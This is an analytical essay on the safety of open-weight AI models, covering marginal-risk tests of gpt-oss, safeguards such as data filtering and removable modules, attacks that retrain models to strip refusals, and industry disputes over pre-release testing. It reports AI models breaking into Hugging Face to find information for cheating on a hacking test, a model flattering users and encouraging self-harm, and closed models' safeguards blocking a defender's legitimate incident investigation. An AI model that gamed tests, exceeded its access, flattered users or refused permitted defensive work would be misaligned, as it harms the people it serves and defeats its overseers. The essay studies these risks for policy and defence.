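Compared with other open models, the retrained gpt-oss was about level with Kimi K2 on laboratory knowledge and slightly better than DeepSeek at correcting published procedures. On a new test built from procedures that experts had never put online, gpt-oss clearly beat all three open models, even before the harmful retraining. That test is probably the hardest to pass by memorising online material, so it deserves more weight than the other tests. Wallace and colleagues concluded that the release might add a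 small amount of biological capability but would not significantly advance the frontier.

In cybersecurity, every version of gpt-oss scored below o3. Retraining barely raised its scores, partly because the original model already complied with all the requests in the tests. None of the tested models could break into a simulated network without hints. The researchers estimated that gpt-oss would need 367 attempts per puzzle to solve three-quarters of the professional-level ones. An attacker searching public code in private could make that many attempts, but one trying to stay unnoticed on a live system probably could not.

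The comparison had flaws that could overstate or understate the risk gpt-oss adds. OpenAI did not retrain the other open models or give them the same tools, so it probably underestimated them and made gpt-oss look riskier by comparison. It also judged marginal risk only by test scores. Wallace and colleagues say ease of use might matter too, but they did not measure it. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that the larger model fits on a single high-end graphics processor and the smaller one runs on systems with 16 GB of memory.

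OpenAI asked METR, SecureBio and the researcher Daniel Kang to review the method. They received a draft and unpublished details of the training data, and had a one-hour session to ask questions. They made 22 recommendations, and OpenAI acted on 11, including 9 of the 12 the reviewers had marked most urgent. The changes included the new test of unpublished procedures, on which gpt-oss stood out most from other open models. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group then concluded that even the retrained model did not reach High in biology or cybersecurity, and OpenAI released gpt-oss.

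Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel object in *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* that OpenAI relied on a moving target and had no external oversight. The claim about oversight is too strong for the testing, because outsiders reviewed the method and changed it. But OpenAI could reject their advice, and did so half the time, so the claim is fair for the decision.

The complaint about a moving baseline is well founded. OpenAI began by comparing gpt-oss mainly with DeepSeek R1. Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking came out during the assessment, and OpenAI cites their performance to explain why gpt-oss did not significantly advance the state of the art. They came out too late for the SecureBio tests, where gpt-oss was ahead of the only open model in the comparison. If OpenAI had finished a few weeks earlier, the same weights might have looked like a larger advance.

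The best open models have become much more capable since OpenAI released gpt-oss. On general tests, gpt-oss-120b came close to o4-mini, one of OpenAI's smaller closed models. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (Zhang, 2026) reports that by December 2025 an open-weight DeepSeek model scored above GPT-5 on many tests of reasoning. In January 2026, Kimi K2.5 set records in searching and browsing, the skill that OpenAI had trained to make gpt-oss more dangerous in biology. These are general tests, so they do not show how much more the newer models would help with a weapon. But a developer that now compares its release with the best open model has a much higher baseline than OpenAI had.

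Wallace and colleagues advised open developers to consider absolute risk as well as added risk, because a series of releases could reach High or Critical without any single release being a clear jump. They also expected that even small open models might reach High if progress continued at the same pace. OpenAI used both measures when it decided to release gpt-oss, and its finding that the model stayed below High did not depend on what DeepSeek or Moonshot AI had published. A later developer that copied only the comparison with other open models would leave out half of OpenAI's case for release.

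### When a rival sets the baseline

Closed developers use marginal risk too. GovAI's *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* finds that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon all indicate in their safety policies that they consider risk relative to competitors' models, which could lead them to relax their safeguards when a competitor's are weaker. In a clause quoted by Stelling and colleagues, Google reasons that its release is less likely to increase risk materially if another public model has reached the same capability level with less effective protection against misuse.

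Judging a model by the risk it adds makes sense for some kinds of misuse. Someone who wants help with a weapon needs only one model that will give it, so a second model with weak safeguards may add little risk. GovAI points out that accidents are different, because the harm tends to grow with the number of users. As an invented example, suppose a chatbot with 10 million users gives dangerous health advice to 1 in 100,000 of them each year, or 100 people. If its developer relaxes the safeguards to match a rival whose rate is 5 in 100,000, another 400 people a year get dangerous advice, even though the chatbot is no riskier than its rival.

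A company may also misjudge a rival's model, because it is difficult to test the model thoroughly or to confirm that its safeguards are weaker, particularly when they run on the rival's servers. GovAI warns that a company could wrongly conclude that it can relax its own safeguards without increasing the risk. Companies have an incentive to make this mistake, since weaker safeguards cost less and annoy fewer customers.

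OpenAI's policy allows such a change only if the company rigorously confirms that the change does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, acknowledges it publicly, and keeps its safeguards more protective than the rival's. This is better than simply matching the rival, but GovAI thinks that assessing risk this way could still erode safety standards, even if total risk stayed the same at first.

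Open releases matter when judging added risk because anyone can test the weights and users can remove the refusals. A capable open-weight model can therefore give closed developers a reason to be less strict, while open developers cite capable closed models as evidence that their own releases add little risk.

### Using both measures

Aviation regulators keep risks from accumulating this way by dividing one overall limit among an aircraft's possible failures. This works because one manufacturer designs the whole aircraft and can count the possible failures. Nobody controls how many AI models appear in a year, and no developer can be sure how much of a shared limit the others have used. Someone outside the companies would have to estimate the total risk and divide the limit among them.

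A single developer can still use both a comparison with other models and a fixed limit on risk. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) propose one such approach in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, from Concordia AI, an organisation that works on AI safety, and Z.ai, the developer of the open-weight GLM models. The framework uses marginal risk to decide how much scrutiny a release needs. A model that exceeds the best closed models gets the most intensive evaluation and an outside audit, while one well below them gets lighter checks. Separately, a developer must suspend a release that crosses a "red line", such as a specified level of danger in biology or cyber attacks.

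Tse and colleagues also warn that small increases can add up over successive releases, so they want developers to review their thresholds periodically. They argue that an open-weight model should count as dangerous at a lower level of ability than a closed one, because more people can modify it and the developer cannot monitor them. This argument is notable because an open-weight developer helped write it, conceding much of what closed developers say about published weights. Z.ai cited the risk of harmful use and let selected security partners test GLM-5.3 before it published the weights.

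The weak point is that models below the closed frontier get lighter scrutiny. Each time a company such as OpenAI releases a stronger closed model, an open model of unchanged ability falls further behind and qualifies for fewer checks, though it is no less dangerous than before. Safety would then depend on the red lines, which work only if developers don't move them as well.

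## Can an open-weight developer offer the same safety evidence as a closed one?

A red line on dangerous ability works only if the developer can show that its model stays below the line. A closed developer can instead admit that its model has the ability and argue that safeguards prevent the harm, as OpenAI did for GPT-6 Astra. A developer that publishes its weights gives up most of those safeguards, so it needs different evidence.

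### Which safeguards survive publication?

The table lists eight safeguards that standards and company policies commonly ask for, and what happens to each once anyone can download the weights.

| Safeguard | After publication | In practice |
|---|---|---|
| Trained refusals | Survive, but weakly | Every copy starts with them, and further training can remove them |
| Input and output filters | Pass to whoever runs the model | The developer can publish a filter with the weights, but users can leave it out |
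| Account checks | Pass to hosting services | A person with a private copy needs no account |
| Usage monitoring | Passes to hosting services | Nobody monitors a private copy |
| Staged access | Disappears | It works only before publication |
| Later correction | Passes to whoever runs the model | The developer can publish a better version, but users decide whether to switch |
| Withdrawal | Disappears | The developer can delete its own download page, but not other people's copies |
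| Incident reporting | Survives in part | The developer can report what others tell it, but has no logs of private use |

Trained refusals are the only safeguard built into the weights themselves, and they are easy to lose. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) reports that people have retrained thousands of open-weight text models specifically to disable their safeguards. Retraining the largest models takes skill and computing power, but one team can do it and then, as Tse and colleagues point out, publish the altered model for ordinary users to download. Refusals can also weaken by accident, for instance when a hospital retrains a model on its own harmless records.

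Filters that users can switch off still have some value. A school that wants to block dangerous requests can use the filter that came with the model, and an unskilled malicious user may not know how to remove it. Hosting services can do more, because many people use open models through them without downloading the weights. These services can check accounts and watch for abuse much as a closed developer does, but a user they suspend can download the model instead.

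Open-weight developers have no substitute for withdrawing a model, because they cannot recall copies that people have already downloaded. In April 2025, OpenAI reversed an update to GPT-4o after outside testers found that the model flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. It could not have done the same for its open-weight model gpt-oss-120b, which is downloaded over 3 million times a month, according to Casper and colleagues.

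To make a safety case about deliberate misuse, an open-weight developer mainly has to show that the model would be little help to someone trying to cause harm, even after its weights have been modified.

### Leaving dangerous knowledge out

One way to limit that help is to remove dangerous material from the training data, so that the model never learns it. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper et al., 2025) tested this for biology. The team, from EleutherAI, the UK AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford, trained several models of 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on 550 billion tokens (words or parts of words). They trained some models on all the data and others on a filtered version.

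The filter first searched each document for terms linked to dangerous biology, and more than 90% of documents contained too few to need a closer look. In the full version of the filter, a small classifier then judged whether each remaining document was hazardous or ordinary science. The two steps together took less than 1% of the computing power used for training. For the main training phase, however, the researchers were more cautious and removed everything the term search caught, which was about 8% of the documents and included much harmless material.

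The researchers measured the result with public multiple-choice questions about biology that is related to weapons but harmless in itself. Always picking the longest of the four answers scored 46% on the original test, so they dropped questions that other models could answer from the options alone. They also ran a version in which the model rated each answer separately. The filtered models did no better than chance on that version, and their scores on general subjects did not noticeably fall.

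The researchers then attacked the models by retraining them on 305 million tokens of the kind of biology text that had been filtered out, in about 10,000 steps. The filtered models withstood over ten times as much retraining as models whose safeguards were added after ordinary training. Retraining on harmless encyclopedia articles also didn't restore the dangerous knowledge in the filtered models, though it quickly undid the safeguards added after training.

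This is the best evidence so far that a safeguard can survive the publication of a model's weights, but the attack took only about 17 hours on two high-end graphics processors, which would cost roughly $100 at an assumed $3 per processor-hour. OpenAI assumed an attacker with millions of dollars when it tested gpt-oss. The *Deep Ignorance* result therefore shows that a model can resist a hobbyist with a good collection of papers, but not whether it could resist a well-funded laboratory. The models were also small, and the questions tested factual knowledge, which is only part of what making a weapon requires.

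Filtering also doesn't prevent a model from using information that someone supplies. When O'Brien and colleagues gave the filtered models a relevant scientific abstract, the models answered questions about it well. A second safeguard, which scrambles the model's internal processing of harmful topics, reduced this problem. But no combination of defences held when attackers both retrained the model and supplied the text.

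O'Brien and colleagues think this may matter little in practice, since a person who can find the right paper could read it without the model. Casper and colleagues are less sure. Human experts search better than novices, so a model with knowledge of the field may also find and combine papers better than one without it. Nobody appears to have tested this on large models.

How well filtering works also seems to depend on the subject. According to Casper and colleagues, it works best when a developer removes an entire scientific field, and less well for a narrow topic or a tendency such as toxic language. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI trained gpt-oss using the filters against dangerous weapons knowledge that it had built for GPT-4o, but Casper and colleagues count this among the cases where filtering proved ineffective. The reason is hard to determine because developers rarely disclose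 how much data they removed. A standard that required only "filtering" would therefore accept both effective and ineffective filtering.

### Making safeguards harder to remove

Other researchers try to protect a model after it has learned something dangerous. They train it to refuse, or to "unlearn" the knowledge, in a way that later training should not easily reverse.

The results have been poor. Developers of these methods often report resistance to thousands of examples of hostile training, but Casper and colleagues find that even the best methods withstand only several hundred steps when other teams attack them. Methods that last longer tend to damage the model's general knowledge or fluency. Unlearning often seems to hide knowledge rather than delete it, so a little further training can bring it back.

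The gap between the developers' results and the outsiders' is a good reason for a standard to require more than the developer's own attack as proof. The developer knows which attacks its method was built to resist, and an outside team is more likely to try others.

### Putting dangerous knowledge in a removable part

With filtering, a developer that wants one version of a model with virology for vaccine researchers and another without it for the public has to train twice. Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, propose a way to get both from one training run. The work comes from AE Studio, a technology company, in collaboration with Anthropic.

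The method, called GRAM, adds a small module to each layer of the model for each sensitive subject. When the model trains on general text, the shared core learns as usual. When it trains on virology, for example, the virology module always learns, but the core learns only some of the time, with a one in two chance in the main experiment. The developer can later delete the module, which should remove most of the specialist knowledge.

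The researchers measure what remains with a "compute ratio":

compute ratio = training the ordinary model needed to predict a subject equally well ÷ its full training

A ratio of 1 means the altered model predicts text on the subject as well as the ordinary model does. A ratio of 0.6 means it does only as well as the ordinary model did 60% of the way through training. The developer wants a ratio near 1 for subjects it keeps and a low ratio for subjects it removes.

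On simple children's stories, GRAM reached an average ratio of 0.95 for the story topics it kept, against 0.96 for models trained separately on filtered data. The ratio for one removed topic fell to 0.61, against 0.65 with filtering. The researchers then trained a model of 800 million parameters with separate modules for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and a rare programming language. GRAM again performed about as well as filtering, and it took a fifth as much training to produce five versions of the model.

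GRAM did better than filtering when the data had incomplete labels, which is likely in practice because nobody can check billions of documents by hand. With labels on only half the data, the ratio for removed subjects was 0.60 under GRAM and 0.85 under filtering. This is probably because a module that has specialised in virology also absorbs most of what the model learns from unlabelled virology papers.

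A ratio of 0.6 is far from complete ignorance. Roland and colleagues suggest that much of this ratio reflects general language skill in small models, and they found that removal improved as they scaled up to 5 billion parameters. Their retraining attack used only about half a million tokens, some 600 times fewer than the attack in *Deep Ignorance*, so the two results do not show equal resistance. They measured text prediction rather than task performance and had not tried the method at the scale of leading models. Anthropic has not applied the method to its production models.

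They also did not know whether the separation would survive the later training that turns a raw model into an assistant. *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* (2026) offers a possible answer for mixture-of-experts models, in which a router sends each piece of text to a few specialised sub-networks. The router keeps sending hazardous text to the same sub-networks during later training, so new hazardous knowledge collects there. The developer removes those sub-networks before publishing the weights and keeps the complete model for authorised users.

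This arrangement would suit a company that both publishes weights and runs its own service. A volunteer project with no service could publish the reduced model but would have no controlled way to give vaccine researchers the full one.

### Testing the worst version before release

A closed developer can test its model with the safeguards on, because that is what users will get, while an open developer has to test what a skilled attacker could turn the model into, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss. Tse and colleagues recommend measuring dangerous abilities with the safeguards intact and with them removed, since evidence suggests that the gap between the two results grows with model size. They also recommend repeating the tests after any material change to the training, tools or form of release.

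A test's result depends on who the imagined attacker is. Zhang proposes that, before testing, developers specify the attacker's technical skill, subject knowledge, organisation, infrastructure, money and time. This would stop a developer from deciding after a bad result that such an attacker was unrealistic. It would also show readers that a test simulating a $100 attack is not comparable to one simulating a million-dollar attack.

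Few open developers had published such tests by October 2025. Casper and colleagues examined the documentation of ten widely downloaded model families released that year. The documentation for six mentioned curating data for safety, though in some cases this meant data used late in training. Only gpt-oss's documentation reported a test of deliberate tampering, and none reported tamper-resistant training or a staged release. Developers may have taken precautions they didn't document, but customers and regulators cannot rely on unpublished evidence.

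Z.ai has since changed its practice on one of these points. The survey found no mention of any of the safeguards for its GLM-4.5. For GLM-5.3, Z.ai had security partners test the model early, then offered access through its own service, and published the weights only after completing its safety evaluations. While a model is available only through the developer's service, the developer can see what people try to do with it and can still decide not to release the weights, but anyone planning serious misuse can wait until the weights are published.

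Even a thorough test covers only the attacks known at the time. Better retraining methods, or tools that let a model search and act, may later make the same weights more dangerous. Testing can't prove that a closed model is safe either, but its developer can add a safeguard or withdraw the model after learning of a new attack.

### What outsiders can check

Open developers have an advantage in independent testing, because anyone with enough skill and computing power can repeat their tests, try new attacks and publish the results without permission. O'Brien and colleagues released their models, data and code, so a sceptic can rerun the retraining attack with a larger budget. With a closed model, the company decides who may test it, how deeply and sometimes for how long.

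Published weights also let researchers study how a model works inside, for example by tracing which internal signals accompany a refusal or looking for signs that the model behaves differently when it recognises a test. A service that only returns text does not allow most of this work. Casper and colleagues cite DeepSeek-R1, whose release let independent researchers do safety work on a model close to the frontier.

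Outsiders who have only a model's weights cannot repeat its training without the data and code, and they cannot easily confirm that the developer filtered its data as it claims. Cryptographic proofs of training might one day let outsiders check such claims without seeing the data, but they still require far too much computation for large models. Closed developers tend to disclose even less. Fortune reported that companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic avoid revealing details of how they train their models, for competitive reasons and because of copyright risks.

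The main drawback of outside scrutiny is that it usually comes after release. Most independent researchers get a model when everyone else does, so if they find a serious danger, attackers already have the weights. Their findings can still improve the next model and warn people who run the current one. For a standard to count this evidence toward a release decision, selected outsiders need full access to the weights before release.

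### The intrusion at Hugging Face

Supporters of open weights often cite the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI says GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased model carried out the attack to find information that would help them cheat in a test of their hacking skills. They got in through the system that processes uploaded datasets and reached some internal data and credentials. SC Media's *Hugging Face uses GLM 5.2 to investigate AI agent-driven cyberattack* reports that Hugging Face found no sign of changes to the public models it hosts.

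After closed models blocked much of the work, Hugging Face used the open-weight GLM-5.2 to analyse more than 17,000 actions by the attackers. Running the model on its own machines also kept the stolen credentials and the attackers' data inside the company. Exame's *Como um modelo de IA chinês salvou a Hugging Face* (2026) describes the open model's advantage as control, not performance.

Accounts differ on how much GLM-5.2 achieved. Mint's *OpenAI couldn't stop its own rogue AI. A Chinese model did* quotes Hugging Face's head of machine learning as saying the model helped the company contain the attack very quickly. Hugging Face's own technical account, *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026), describes using the model to investigate the intrusion, which a separate system had detected. Even this more modest account shows that safeguards on a closed model can hinder a defender during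 an emergency, and that a model the defender controls can solve that problem.

The case is weak evidence about whether closed or open models are more dangerous. OpenAI had reduced the models' refusals for the test, and the failure happened in its own research environment, not in a customer product. An open developer that tested an equally capable model in an equally insecure environment could have caused the same breach before publishing anything.

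One successful defence also does not show that open weights help defenders more than attackers. That depends on how often each side uses such models and how much each gains. A closed model might also have worked if Hugging Face had already had special access to one. SC Media mentions two programmes that give trusted defenders access to the most capable cyber models, OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber and Anthropic's Project Glasswing. Such a programme would remove much of the obstruction, but the defender would still need the provider's approval and might have to send it sensitive data.

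### How much time does the lag give defenders?

Open models usually trail the best closed ones, which gives society some warning of what will soon be available without safeguards. Zhang cites an estimate by the research institute Epoch AI that the lag is six months to a year. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) cites an earlier Epoch estimate, from 2024, of 5 to 22 months depending on the task. Both estimates predate the leading models of late 2026, so they are only a rough guide.

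These estimates also cover AI ability in general, and the lag for cyber attacks may be shorter or longer. If open models also trail by six months to a year in cyber attacks, an open-weight match for GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI declared Critical on 1 September 2026, would appear between March and September 2027. Using the extremes of the 2024 estimate, it could appear anytime from February 2027 to July 2028.

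Defenders cannot use all of that time. Suppose the lag is nine months, and it takes two months to establish what the closed model can do and five more to find and repair the flaws it exposes (the last two figures are invented). Defenders would have two months to spare, but with a six-month lag they would finish a month late. Zhang notes that attackers need only one flaw that somebody has missed, and a hospital that runs old equipment may need far longer than five months to find and repair its flaws.

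The lag helps only if defenders can use the closed model while attackers cannot. If the model's safeguards also block the people repairing the flaws, as they blocked Hugging Face, the lag brings little benefit. A long lag therefore strengthens the case for publishing an open model, provided closed developers use the time to equip defenders. If the lag is short, an open developer needs stronger evidence of its own before release.

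### Can one standard accept different evidence?

A standard could require the same result from both kinds of developer and let each prove it differently. For example, it might bar a model from raising novices' success rate on a harmless stand-in for a weapons task by more than 2 percentage points (an invented figure).

A closed model might raise novices' success rate by 20 points without safeguards. If the safeguards completely stop 19 out of 20 novices, the average increase is 1 point, and the model passes. An open developer that has filtered its training data might find an increase of 1.5 points after its testers have tried their hardest to raise it, so its model passes as well. If the closed developer published its weights, the relevant figure would be 20 points and the same model would fail, because the public would face a greater risk.

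The EU's code of practice already does some of this. According to Özcan and colleagues, it puts more emphasis on safeguards before release, documentation and warnings to those who build on the model, because developers can't easily monitor open weights after release. These provisions are separate from the exemptions in the law itself.

Equal results are harder to define over time. The closed developer's 1 point holds only while its filters work. If a way around them spreads online, the increase could approach 20 points until the developer finds and fixes the fault, so its evidence should include how quickly it can do that. The open developer's 1.5 points must hold for as long as anyone keeps a copy, even against attacks nobody has invented yet, so it would need a larger safety margin at release.

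Removing dangerous knowledge from a model works worst where the same knowledge serves attack and defence. Virology is a fairly separate field, and most users would not miss its most dangerous parts. In cybersecurity, however, finding a flaw is the first step in both repairing and exploiting it. If Z.ai had removed that ability from GLM-5.2, the model would have been safer to publish but much less useful to Hugging Face. Once an open model becomes highly capable in such a field, its developer can no longer argue that the weights are harmless and has no reliable safeguard to offer instead.

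Some requirements also call for continuing control after release rather than a result the developer can prove in advance. No test before release can replace the ability to withdraw a model, and a developer cannot report an incident that only the user of a private copy has seen. A standard can assign some of these duties to hosting services, but nobody can carry them out for private copies. If a model's safety depends on these duties, a standard that requires equal results would allow a closed release but not an open one.

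## What do open and closed developers ask for, and whom do they want to decide?

In July 2026, American technology companies argued publicly about open-weight models, after reports that some US officials were considering banning American businesses from using Chinese ones. Neither side wanted a ban, but they disagreed about whether a developer should have to pass a safety test before publishing its weights, and about who should set the test.

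### The letter for open weights

On 24 July, 25 companies and organisations published an open letter, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (Microsoft, 2026). By 3 August it had more than 270 signatories. They include developers such as Meta, Mistral and Cohere, and organisations that host or support open models, such as Hugging Face, Mozilla and EleutherAI. Chip makers, cloud companies, investors and businesses that mainly buy AI, such as Uber and Spotify, signed too. OpenAI and Google are also signatories, but Anthropic and the main Chinese developers are not. Because the letter is about American leadership, the Chinese developers' absence is weak evidence of their views.

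Much of the signatories' case is economic. A company that downloads a model can keep its data in-house, choose a cheap model for routine work and avoid dependence on one provider. The signatories also argue that openness can improve safety. Outside researchers can look for faults in an open model, whereas a closed one may fail in ways outsiders can't detect. If only a few closed providers supply everyone, one failure can affect a large part of the economy.

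The signatories accept that open weights carry "real and distinct risks" once they leave the developer's control, but argue that defenders need models as capable as the attackers'. They ask policymakers to avoid "premature restrictions", widen access to computing power, and invest in shared datasets and evaluation tools. They also defend distillation (training one model on another's outputs) and want narrow legal remedies for unlawful copying.

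"Premature" implies that some restrictions might be justified later, but the signatories don't specify what evidence would justify them. They want protections tied to "real and demonstrated harms". That rule is workable for a harm such as spam, because each case is small and a regulator can learn from the first few. But it would delay protections against a weapon that could kill thousands until after a disaster.

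### Anthropic's reply

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, replied on 27 July. He called open-weight models without dangerous abilities a public good and denied that Anthropic had ever advocated a ban. He argued that banning American businesses from using them would not stop attackers, who are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses. It also would not address his main fear, that an authoritarian government will build the most powerful models and use them for war and repression, perhaps without releasing them.

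Amodei asks for three other measures. He wants the United States to stop powerful chips from reaching China and to act against industrial-scale distillation. He also wants mandatory testing of all sufficiently capable models, open and closed, before release. The tests would cover cyber risks, biological risks and alignment (whether a model acts as its developers intend). Less capable models would be exempt. Amodei thinks the testing would have to be global to be effective, and that China might cooperate because it too has an interest in preventing biological attacks.

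Like Amodei, the signatories want rigorous evaluation and red teaming, and he agrees with them that open weights widen access and give customers more control. They disagree about who should bear the burden of proof. The letter's approach requires anyone who wants a restriction to show that open weights cause harm, while Amodei's requires developers to have a model tested before anyone can download it.

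Amodei also doubts that broad access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers. The signatories draw their example from cybersecurity, while he worries most about biology. A capable model might help someone quickly weaponise a virus with widely available materials, but developing and distributing a defence takes years, even with an effort like Operation Warp Speed, the American Covid vaccine programme.

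Each side could be right about its own example. A cloud company can sometimes fix a software flaw the day it finds it, but no health service can vaccinate a population that fast. A single rule for all open weights would therefore probably be too strict for cybersecurity or too lax for biology.

Amodei does not specify what a model must do to pass. If passing depends on safeguards that stop working once a model's weights are published, the test would in effect ban the open release of models above a certain level of ability, though that might be the right result. Amodei says tests should establish whether open models pose a greater risk, and he points to research on removable modules by AE Studio and Anthropic as a possible way to reduce that risk. Until such methods work on leading models, open developers have reason to ask what the pass mark is before they agree to the test.

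### What volunteers and academics ask for

No university signed the July letter. Academic and volunteer projects have narrower concerns than the companies that usually speak for openness, and some of these projects had stated theirs years before the letter.

In July 2023, while the EU was negotiating its AI Act, Hugging Face, GitHub, EleutherAI, Creative Commons and two other groups published *Supporting Open Source and Open Science in the EU AI Act*. They wanted the law to make clear that sharing a component in a public repository is different from selling a product. They also asked for duties proportionate to how a model is developed and used, and for permission to run limited tests in real conditions. They accepted that the most capable models needed some regulation.

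These projects' first concern is cost. Suppose a university laboratory spends €300,000 training a model, and the required tests and paperwork cost another €150,000 (both figures are invented). The extra €150,000 raises the laboratory's costs by half, but a large company would hardly notice it. Many projects therefore want an exemption for small models. They also don't want to be liable for what strangers do to a model after downloading it.

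These concerns became a public dispute in 2024 over California's SB 1047, a bill covering models that cost more than $100 million to train. It would have required their developers to be able to shut down the copies they controlled and to take reasonable care to prevent catastrophic misuse. The duty of care would also have covered versions that other people had retrained for less than $10 million.

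Hardly any volunteer project could afford to train a model of that size. But many build on models that large companies publish, and they feared that companies such as Meta would stop publishing weights if they had to answer for other people's changes. Mozilla, Hugging Face and EleutherAI jointly wrote to legislators with concerns about the bill. The companies' positions on the bill did not match their release practices. Meta, Google and OpenAI opposed it, while Anthropic concluded, after amendments, that its benefits probably outweighed its costs. Elon Musk supported it, although his company xAI had published the weights of its Grok-1 model that March.

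Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024, partly because it singled out the largest and most expensive models when smaller, specialised ones might be just as dangerous. His objection also applies to the exemption that small projects want. Training cost is easy for a regulator to check, but it is a poor guide to danger in a field like biology, where a small model trained on the right data may be more useful to an attacker than a large chatbot. An exemption based on what a model can do would be more accurate, but somebody would then have to test the model, which brings back the problem of paying for tests.

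A free screening test could solve much of this. A laboratory would submit its model to a public or industry-funded facility and face further duties only if the result was worrying. The July signatories' request for shared evaluation tools fits this idea.

Liability is harder to settle. A volunteer can't predict everything a stranger might do with a model, but anyone who publishes a capable one can foresee that people will remove its refusals, because they routinely do. It seems fair to hold the developer responsible for dangers that modest retraining would expose, and the person who retrains the model responsible for abilities that took much more work to add. SB 1047 would have drawn this line at $10 million of retraining, which is far more than most hobbyists could spend but within reach of a well-funded company.

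### Does the dispute divide open developers from closed ones?

In *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, published ten days before the letter, Demis Hassabis, then head of Google DeepMind, proposed an American body that would test the most capable models before release. *Hassabis’ AI Standards Idea Gets Support*, by Peers, reports that Sam Altman of OpenAI, Satya Nadella of Microsoft and Jack Dorsey of the payments company Block praised the idea. Their three companies and Google also signed the letter. A company could therefore support both open weights and outside tests for the strongest models.

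The table summarises where some of the main organisations stand, based on their statements and on the policies they have published or signed.

| | What it releases | How it would judge risk | Testing before release | Who should decide |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Closed models | Tests for dangerous abilities | Mandatory for all sufficiently capable models | A US-led standards body, with testing eventually global |
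| OpenAI | Mostly closed models, some open weights | Capability thresholds, plus added risk for open weights | By outsiders, for frontier models | A US-led standards body |
| Google | Closed Gemini models, open-weight Gemma models | Tests for dangerous abilities | Voluntary at first, then required | A standards body with open-source representatives on its board |
| Meta | Both | Whether the model makes possible a harm that other tools do not | Voluntary | Each company, with outside auditors |
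| Nvidia | Chips, and some open weights | Demonstrated harm | Voluntary | Each company, with outside auditors |
| Mistral | Mostly open weights | The risk tiers it sets under the EU code | Required by the code, which it chose to sign | The developer, with the EU's AI Office able to question the result |
| Cohere | Private installations for businesses, some open weights | Scientific evidence | Supports guardrails | The public and government, consulting industry |
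| Hugging Face and EleutherAI | Open models and tools | Added risk | In proportion to the project | Public authorities, with open developers taking part |
| Z.ai | Open weights | Added risk, plus fixed red lines | Its own tests, with an outside audit for the strongest models | The developer |

The companies with the most capable models are asking for a powerful testing body. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reported in July that Amodei, Altman and Hassabis broadly agreed on outside testing and on a US-led body that could limit access to systems it considered too dangerous. Companies a little behind them, and those that sell chips and services to the whole industry, tend to be warier of rules that the leaders would shape. This division explains the positions in the table better than the division between open and closed models. Exceptions include Microsoft, which supports the testing body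 but isn't one of the three leaders.

OpenAI and Google signed the letter but did not join the Open Secure AI Alliance, a separate coalition. Their absence is weak evidence of their views, because a company can stay out of a coalition for many reasons. Signing the letter also required little of them and doesn't commit them to publishing their best models.

Individual companies also ask for different things at different times. In July 2025, Mistral's chief executive and other European executives called for a two-year pause in applying the AI Act. The same month, Mistral signed the EU code that Meta refused to sign.

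### Money and conviction

Most participants would profit from the rules they recommend. Nvidia sells chips to companies that train models, and can sell more if hospitals, banks and governments run open models on their own machines. Cloud companies earn money from hosting models that others paid to develop, and investors such as Andreessen Horowitz own shares in startups that build on those models. Businesses that buy AI want lower prices.

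Anthropic has the opposite interest. If a hospital group can run an open model for $300,000 a year, a closed developer will struggle to charge it $1 million for similar work (both figures are invented). A rule that delays or prevents the release of strong open models would protect that income. Limits on distillation and on chip sales to China would also hold back Anthropic's Chinese competitors. Amodei acknowledges that a ban on open-weight models would shield American AI companies from competition, but says this has never been his goal.

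Since motives can't be checked, a better test of a proposal is whether it would burden the developer making it. Mandatory testing would burden Anthropic, because it would apply to Anthropic's models first and could delay them. The limits on chips and distillation would mostly burden other companies. The letter's signatories concede that open weights are risky but accept no new duty as a result. By this measure, Z.ai made the largest concession when it helped write a framework that sets stricter danger limits for open models, the kind it publishes.

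The disagreement would probably remain without commercial interests, because people with no product to protect are on both sides. EleutherAI has little to sell and wants openness, though its researchers also helped develop the best-tested method for keeping dangerous biological knowledge out of published weights. MIRI's researchers sell no models, and they want developers to stop at levels of risk that most companies would accept.

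Better evidence could narrow the disagreement between open and closed developers. In cybersecurity, researchers could compare how many flaws defenders find and repair using open models with how many attacks use those models. In biology, they would have to use harmless stand-in tasks, because nobody wants to wait for real cases of misuse. Both sides would then be arguing about the same numbers, though they would still have to decide how much risk is acceptable.

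### From a public body to a private one

Hassabis wanted a standards body under federal oversight, funded mostly by industry. Its board would include independent technical experts and open-source representatives. The body would choose a set of benchmarks, and any model that scored above certain thresholds would count as "frontier-class". Developers would submit such models for review up to 30 days before release, voluntarily at first. Once the tests had proved reliable, developers could deploy a model in the United States only if it passed them.

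The tests would cover cyber attacks, biological threats, deception and attempts to get around safeguards. The body would update them often, perhaps every quarter, and eventually write its own secret tests so that developers could not train for them. It could also coordinate a slowdown if the danger became serious enough. Open and closed frontier models from any country could fall under the same rules. Models below the threshold, including most from startups and universities, would be exempt.

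A threshold that rises with the state of the art could exempt models that should be reviewed. Suppose a reviewing body examines every model that scores above 80 on a benchmark this year, and raises the cutoff to 90 next year. A closed model that scores 85 this year would have to pass the review, but an open model that scores 85 next year would not, even though it is harder to control. To prevent this, the body would need a fixed cutoff for dangerous abilities alongside the rising one for general ability.

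Hassabis also expects developers to work with the body on serious flaws found after release, but this would do little for open weights that people have already downloaded. The requirement to pass would also be hard to enforce, because a developer outside the United States could post its weights on a foreign website for Americans to download.

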